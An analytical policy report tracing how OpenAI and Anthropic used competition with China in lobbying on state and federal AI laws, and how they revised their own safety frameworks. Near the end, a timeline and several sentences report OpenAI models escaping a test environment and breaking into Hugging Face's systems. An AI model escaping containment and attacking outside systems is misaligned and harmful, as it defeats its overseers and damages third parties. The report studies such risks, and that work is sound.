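That autumn, the White House asked which federal regulations were holding AI back. Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI on 27 October, and this time cited China mainly to argue for more electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. Lehane called the difference the "electron gap" and wanted the United States to build 100 gigawatts of capacity a year, with faster permits for power lines and data centres.

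Lehane's passage on state laws is milder than the one in OpenAI's March submission. He warned that a "patchwork of state-level national security regulations" could weaken America's global leadership, but did not mention China there. He would still let states experiment with policies on child safety, AI literacy and worker training. His submission doesn't mention SB 53, which Newsom had signed four weeks earlier.

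OpenAI again suggested preemption as a reward for cooperation. Companies that chose to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, would get protection from state rules on the safety and security of frontier models. Lehane thought federal regulation should not get ahead of agreed technical standards, which were "still nascent". He also thought any new federal rules should set objectives instead of prescribing methods, protect companies that follow recognised standards, and eventually expire.

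Some of the regulations that OpenAI wanted to relax were obstacles to safety work. For instance, a company that lets a foreign employee test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons might need an export licence, so OpenAI asked for a general exemption. It also wanted immunity for companies that use methods approved by the Department of Justice to test whether their models will produce child sexual abuse material. Granting these requests would make it easier for OpenAI to carry out its own framework, and the case for them doesn't depend on the race with China.

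### The executive order and the campaign groups

By December 2025, the administration was making the race argument itself. After Congress declined to put preemption into the annual defence bill, Trump signed the order on state AI laws on 11 December. The order says that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and that American AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation to win. It could not override state laws, so the companies still needed Congress to preempt them.

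By then, several people and companies in the industry were spending heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants a single national AI policy, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group's leaders said state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the AI race.

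The group made the strongest form of the race argument against a bill that mostly required developers to do what their frameworks already said. Brockman gave the money personally, so the group's claims are not OpenAI's official position. OpenAI itself expressed support for the amended RAISE Act within weeks of the attack on the bill's sponsor. A few amendments would not have satisfied someone who thought the law would help China win, unless their concern was the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

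Meta set up its own groups to support state election candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports transparency rules and opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger protections. The group also wants strict export controls on chips, so here too Anthropic's concern about China led it to ask for restrictions on China. After the November elections, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well.

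### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They hoped to set national standards for oversight without losing America's competitive edge, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

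*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded within a week, telling Congress not to block state rules unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

Amodei set out what such a law should contain in his June essay. He argued that transparency was no longer enough, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a real threat to cybersecurity. He compared AI models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone can fly them. The main proposals were:

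- Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look at cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas. Safeguards would protect companies from political favouritism.
- A government agency would do the testing, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.
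- Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

This is the government veto that Altman had called disastrous a year earlier. Amodei was at least as worried as Altman about losing to China, and wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He proposed denying China advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but did not ask for lighter regulation at home.

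On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter rules for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance (2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Obernolte said the bill would help the United States remain the global leader in AI, so the goal of American leadership can evidently be used to argue for regulating developers as well as against it.

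As of mid-September, eleven AI bills had made it through committee in the House, but none had reached the floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft was considerably weaker than the proposals in Amodei's June essay.

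*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, to block a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

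The court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

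The draft was also weaker on testing. Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft would let them certify themselves. They would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. They could take payment from the developer they were checking, as long as it did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

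The preemption clause covered SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Hashim found it mostly similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act, since neither preempted child safety laws. But Anthropic's version would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as safe. With state laws preempted, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

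Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". He defended preemption by citing federal laws on nuclear safety and medical devices, and by arguing that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill unless it limits regulation somewhere. He did not give China as a reason. He promised to revise the clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a developer is able to shut down its models.

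Mowshowitz found this inadequate. A court can weigh costs against benefits for an ordinary workplace hazard, but some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. By his account, it had already done this informally, and badly, to Anthropic's model Fable 5.

That episode suggests why Anthropic might have wanted a court involved. The administration had also designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Hashim thought the draft came from a company focused on protecting itself from a capricious government. A firm in that position could sincerely want strict rules and still fear giving this administration the power to enforce them. That fear does less to explain the self-certified evaluators, because strict standards for evaluators need not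 give any official power over a particular model.

Anthropic had not asked for preemption in March 2025, but 19 months later it was circulating a draft with a preemption clause. It did not use the China-race argument to support the clause, and a company can have ordinary reasons to prefer a weaker law. The draft therefore counts against the view that developers oppose strong laws mainly because of China.

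In November, Amodei published five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing frontier AI development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that federal legislation had largely stalled but this could change when Democrats took control of Congress in January.

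Amodei went further on 7 December, admitting that the leaked preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a finished bill, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said Anthropic would support all five principles, and that federal law should mainly be a minimum, leaving states free to pass stricter rules. This is a change from June 2025, when he was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws. His new position would also give up the single national rulebook that most of the industry wants.

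### What the new laws require

By then, three states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union had turned parts of the safety frameworks into legal duties.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must explain how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, how it responds to such a model, how it protects model weights and whether it uses outside evaluators. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

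The RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is technically voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and following the code is one way to show that they have done so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. Meta is still subject to the AI Act and has to show compliance another way.

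| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, normally those trained on more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Give to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary |
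| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Only if the developer's framework includes one | Only if the developer's framework includes one | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |

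The last row matters most for the race argument. SB 53 lets California punish a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, but doesn't require any particular promise. A developer could therefore comply by publishing and following a framework with high thresholds, weak safeguards and no promise to stop. The framework could also include a competitor clause.

The European code is stricter. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, which gives the central promise of a safety framework some legal force. But each developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code's effect depends largely on how willing the AI Office is to challenge those criteria.

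### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI responded to these laws by writing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary required by the European code. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

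The new document sorts capabilities into three tiers. For biological and cyber risks, the top two tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

In some respects the legal document is broader:

- It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, as California does. This is a far lower bar than the one in the Preparedness Framework.
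- It covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It still describes its approach to this risk as exploratory, and expects to rely on monitoring after release more than on tests beforehand.
- It has no competitor clause. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework because of a rival, it would still have to keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level under the new document. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among the evidence it may use.

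The new document is less strict about stopping development. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and that a model with acceptable risk may be approved for further development and internal use. This implies that OpenAI would not approve a model with unacceptable risk, but the document omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level.

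It probably matters which document contains the promise, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its official framework, and OpenAI has designated the new one. In February 2026, before the new framework existed, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The same accusation would be harder to make now, because the Preparedness Framework is no longer the document OpenAI designates under SB 53. OpenAI is still not entirely free to ignore it, since SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, though breaking a promise would not necessarily make the original statement misleading.

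Whatever OpenAI's reasons for separating the documents, the effect is that its most expensive promise, to stop developing a Critical model, remains largely voluntary.

The new framework also weakens one of the industry's arguments for preemption. OpenAI was able to meet its framework duties in California and the EU with a single 20-page document because lawmakers had asked for similar things. On frontier safety, complying with several jurisdictions has so far been much less burdensome than the developers' warnings about 50 sets of rules suggested. This example doesn't measure the cost of other state laws or of lawsuits.

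### What keeping a framework now shows

In March 2025, no American law required OpenAI to have a safety framework, but it had one anyway. Someone could have inferred that OpenAI thought some restraint was compatible with competing against China, and therefore that it didn't mean its race argument to apply to every restraint.

Publishing a safety framework was never very strong evidence that a company thought it could adopt safeguards without helping China. The company might have wanted to please customers, keep a promise it had made at the Seoul summit or persuade lawmakers that they didn't need to act. The evidence is weaker now because California law requires large developers to have a framework, so a company could believe that every safeguard helps China and still publish one to avoid a fine.

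Some evidence remains despite the change. The frameworks that developers published before 2026 were voluntary when written. Any promise beyond the legal minimum is still voluntary, and OpenAI has made its voluntary promises easier to study by putting its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI kept its promise to halt at Critical while Chinese developers were catching up, that would suggest it accepts some restraint even at a competitive disadvantage. The Frontier Governance Framework might look almost the same if OpenAI dropped that promise but kept everything the law requires.

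Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, when it could have kept its own framework without helping to bind anyone. OpenAI cited China in arguing against additional state rules, then accepted SB 53 once it was clear how little the law added. This fits the law-only reading fairly well, since that reading predicts that a company will tolerate rules that copy what it already does. It also fits the tactical reading, because a company loses little by praising a law it can no longer stop and can easily follow.

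None of these laws has yet forced a developer to give up something it badly wanted. By supporting SB 53, Anthropic committed to publishing documents it already published. The June 2026 proposals for mandatory testing and a government veto would have constrained it much more, but Anthropic weakened those parts when it turned its ideas into legislative language that autumn.

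## Has a developer loosened its own framework because of competitors?

Anthropic has loosened its framework, and it gave competition as a reason. On 24 February 2026 it adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which dropped the company's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Williams and Freund point out that such frameworks later became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

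### What Anthropic used to promise

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment was about absolute risk, so if the safeguards weren't good enough, Anthropic had to stop even if every other developer carried on. A footnote made an exception concerning careless rivals. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the old policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which leaves out the footnote's exception.

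The old policy was also becoming harder to comply with. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would only have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, not to pause. But the old policy also had a higher threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress, which required stronger safeguards than Anthropic had in place.

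### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic described a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do, so one company can't make the world safe by being careful alone. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concluded that such a pause could make the world less safe.

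This argument contains two claims. The first is that one company pausing alone would remove little danger, which is the marginal-risk reasoning already found in several competitor clauses. The second applies the race argument to a company instead of a country. It is that the company would lose its position by pausing, and that this would do more harm than the pause would prevent.

The second claim works only if it is good for the world to have Anthropic at the frontier. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February alongside the new policy, Anthropic argues that it is, because a leading company can work out how to make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and because policymakers take such a company's warnings more seriously. Anthropic adds that it does not see its position as "something to be preserved at all costs". Still, any developer could say similar things about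 itself, and if they all did, none would pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn, and said that if its competitors were all openly handling catastrophic risks well, Anthropic would match or exceed them.

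Kaplan's explanation differs slightly from the policy's, because competitors can advance quickly in capability and still have decent safeguards. The policy concerns competitors who go ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this "has not yet arisen", though it thought it likely enough to prepare for. The same sentence appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in mid-November. So no competitor with weak safeguards forced Anthropic to drop its promise, and if one had appeared, the old footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards anyway. The best defence of acting early is that rewriting the rule in the middle of a crisis, with a model waiting for release, would have aroused even more suspicion.

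Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition when it announced the new policy. It argued that a single company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements without government help, and that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth while federal action on safety had stalled. Anthropic was thus citing the lack of binding rules as a reason it could not keep its own promise, after OpenAI and others had used competition with China to argue against such rules. To the extent that their lobbying worked, it helped weaken Anthropic's framework, whether or not Anthropic made that argument itself.

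### Which competitors?

The policy names no rival company or country. It refers to "competitors" and "other relevant AI developers", terms that can apply equally to Chinese and American developers.

Sources outside the policy are more specific about who the competitors are. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes the company as racing mainly against OpenAI. Amodei's essays also mention authoritarian rivals. In September 2026, he wrote that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The website for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists among the company's goals a democratic lead in AI and regulation that enforces safe practices everywhere.

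The change fits a worry about American rivals better than a worry about China. If Anthropic had mainly feared China, it could have kept its promise and relied on OpenAI and Google to keep the United States ahead during a pause. It rewrote the promise because it was also unwilling to fall behind those companies, or at least the ones it considered less careful.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

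Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards. The first contains those it expects to implement regardless of what other companies do. The second contains those it thinks the whole industry would have to implement to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
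|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threats | Withstand well-funded attackers, probably with the second-highest of RAND's five security levels |
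| Sabotage an organisation that relies on them heavily | Report on how its models behave and how it monitors them | Show that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' goals and publish the findings | Withstand attackers backed by leading states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

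Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. The two lists differ most on new weapons and automated research, where the safeguards are hardest to build. Anthropic therefore kept the protections it already had in place and loosened the policy mainly for more capable models, which it did not yet have in February.

Many of the company's own plans are not firm either. They come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that Anthropic calls goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress and try not to weaken the goals just because it is failing to reach them. One target is a proposal for governments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic promises in the October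 roadmap to produce a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
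|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own models are at least as safe as theirs |
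| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic promises to use any lead it has over competitors to work on safety, but it doesn't promise to take longer than that lead. If it is eight months ahead and needs a year to make a model safe, the promise doesn't cover the last four months.

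In a close race, both promises to delay apply only if all the competitors are careful. Suppose that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have highly capable models and convincing safety arguments, while Anthropic has a highly capable model and no such argument. Anthropic must then delay until it catches up with them on safety. The policy doesn't mention China, but a single Chinese developer that is a few months behind and has published nothing about its safeguards could end this duty, because Anthropic would no longer have strong evidence that *every* relevant competitor is careful. The duty would end even though Anthropic's two closest rivals were still ahead of it on safety.

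Anthropic also reversed its default for when it is unsure about its rivals. Under version 2.2, it had to pause by default and could justify an exception only if a rival was careless. Under version 3.4, it may go ahead by default and has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Such evidence will often be missing, because developers keep their best models private. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

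The definition of "highly capable" has become important, and Anthropic has revised it twice. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI progress also meets the threshold if it is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice its normal speed, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. That would mean two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplied computing power by 3 and efficiency by 3, for a combined 9-fold gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

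On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, which bases the decision on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold on its own. But the first situation in Appendix A also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so its expectations may satisfy that half of the test.

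The other half is whether a competitor will soon have such a model too. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted an analyst who put Anthropic essentially in the lead, but that is far from clear evidence that nobody else is close. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement of this in the company's newsroom.

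Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic had still been following it in November, the same finding would probably have required the company to have stronger safeguards ready, stop, or publicly invoke the footnote about rivals. In response to that finding, version 3.4 calls for the company's own plans and closer outside review of its risk reports. It calls for a delay only if one of the first two situations in Appendix A applies.

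### When rivals are part of the justification

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Extra duties apply when it decides that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and defends going ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower. It must then describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
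- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage "appropriate regulatory action"

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust appoints some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

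The final duty on the list makes Anthropic's lobbying part of its safety framework. A company that says it can't slow down because others won't has to show that it tried to get everyone to slow down. The duty is weaker than the old footnote, which committed Anthropic to press for regulation. Now Anthropic only has to report what it did, which might not be much. To report honestly on 2026, it would have to include both its support for mandatory testing in June and the weaker draft bill it circulated that autumn.

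The Risk Reports also define absolute risk in an unusual way, as how dangerous the industry would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This accounts for how small marginal risks add up. But Anthropic can still go ahead if the absolute risk is high, and only has to provide more disclosure and get more signatures.

Neither of the two Risk Reports published so far appears to have triggered these duties. In February, Anthropic rated three of its four categories of risk "very low", two of them with qualifications, and rated the fourth, new chemical and biological weapons, "low" with substantial uncertainty. It did list its policy work, including its support for SB 53, but as one of the benefits of being a leading AI company, and wrote that this section might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose. In August, two of the four ratings got worse but none rose above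 "low", according to a cybersecurity blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Since the duties depend on Anthropic's own ratings, those ratings need to be reliable, and there are reasons for doubt:

- METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to some non-public material, and did not think the report adequately supported its "very low" rating.
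- Anthropic discovered later that its filters against biological weapons had been off for a large set of conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The February report came out during that period.
- METR also reviewed the August report. According to Zinner, it calculated from the unredacted figures that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that counts as dramatic acceleration. It thought the public version understated this, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

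Competition also affects what the public can check. Anthropic said it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be sensible, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR and on Anthropic's word.

The next report, due by mid-February 2027, should be the first to cover the period in which Anthropic decided it had met the research threshold. A "low" risk rating will be harder to defend, although meeting the threshold doesn't automatically make the risk high.

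### Criticism and replies

Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He liked the emphasis on public reporting, but worried that without fixed points at which a company has to stop, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about both Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. The original idea was to agree in advance what the company would do if a threshold was crossed, and he wants companies to honour this even when it seems silly at the time. He also found the Risk Reports much more informative than he had expected,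 and thought both companies had made good decisions so far about which models to release.

Anthropic's main reply is that it can still pause. Readers of version 3.0 were unsure about this, so in April the company added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In the current version, it goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even when Appendix A doesn't require it. This has some value as a statement of intent. But the old policy was valuable because outsiders could learn from it what Anthropic would do when pausing would hurt its business, and they can't learn that from a statement that it is free to pause.

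A better reply is that the old promise may not have been believable. If Anthropic would never have stopped for a year while OpenAI carried on, it is more honest to say so, and governments then know they can't rely on voluntary restraint. The new policy also contains firm commitments that the old one lacked, such as regular risk reports and, for highly capable models, an outside review whenever the public version of a report leaves out too much. Few of these commitments require Anthropic to stop, since most are about disclosure.

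Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees with Anthropic about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is far shorter. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible "without losing to China". In his view, using a lead for safety work, as promised in Appendix A, can't provide enough time, whoever has the lead.

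Anthropic partly agrees. In the policy, it says the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid "a race to the bottom". In the autumn, Amodei called for coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls.

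### Have other developers done the same?

GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they weigh their models' risks against those of competitors' models. Its list does not include xAI. GovAI considers it often appropriate to measure a model's marginal risk against some baseline, because this shows how much difference the model makes.

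Weighing a rival's model in a risk assessment is a smaller step than withdrawing a promise because of what rivals might do. Google DeepMind's promise to stop had never been as firm as Anthropic's, so it had less to withdraw. Meta moved in the other direction, since its reworded thresholds depend less on what rivals do. OpenAI has kept its April 2025 competitor clause, in which it promises to stay more protective than the rival, but Anthropic makes no such promise about careless rivals.

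### What this implies for the race argument

The law-only reading does not fit Anthropic well, because the company came close to the opposite view. It decided that keeping its own promise would put it at too great a disadvantage against competitors, and it asked for binding rules so that they would have to be careful too.

The any-restraint reading is right that Anthropic applied an argument about falling behind to its own safety policy, and did so before any rival had created the danger it described. But the reading also implies that a company will oppose federal rules that slow all American developers equally, and Anthropic has asked for such rules. Anthropic holds that a restraint is harmful if only one developer accepts it but beneficial if they all do. Since no American law can bind Chinese developers, Anthropic still needs an answer to the race argument at the national level, and its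 answer has been export controls and talks with China.

The tactical reading is harder to rule out. A company that simply wanted to drop a burdensome promise could also have blamed its competitors and called for regulation it didn't expect to pass. The weak draft bill of October 2026 gives this suspicion some support. But a company acting only tactically would have had little reason to tell investors that it had met its most serious threshold, and would have been unlikely to slow down when nothing required it to. According to Parekh, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks that November, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary.

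## What have developers done when their own safety rules threatened to slow them?

The most demanding promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was to stop developing any model that reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI for the first time had a model that might meet that threshold. It slowed down for a few weeks, released the model in early September, and cancelled the release of its successor later that month.

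### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

The promised halt was to last until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause, covering only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. Other work on Astra could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

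| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models escape a test environment and break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Astra plays no part. |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses work on it that falls short of the new controls. |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is on hold. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run. |
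| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release. |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations first. |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how the promise is read. On a lenient reading, OpenAI only had to specify its safeguards, which it did by listing new controls in the same announcement as the finding, so the halt ended almost as soon as it began. On a stricter reading, the safeguards also had to reduce the risk enough during development, so work on Astra should have stopped until they did. OpenAI seems to have applied this stricter test to each piece of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that some Astra training already met the new requirements on 18 August, while "a significant number of workloads" remained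 paused.

OpenAI also benefited from the timing of the formal designation. It called Astra Critical only on 1 September, in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient. So it never publicly described Astra as both definitely Critical and inadequately protected, which is the situation the halt was meant to cover.

The two-week pause is weaker evidence about the framework than it first appears, because OpenAI might have paused even if Astra had scored well below Critical. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also connected the slowdown with a model's escape from its test environment.

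OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack.

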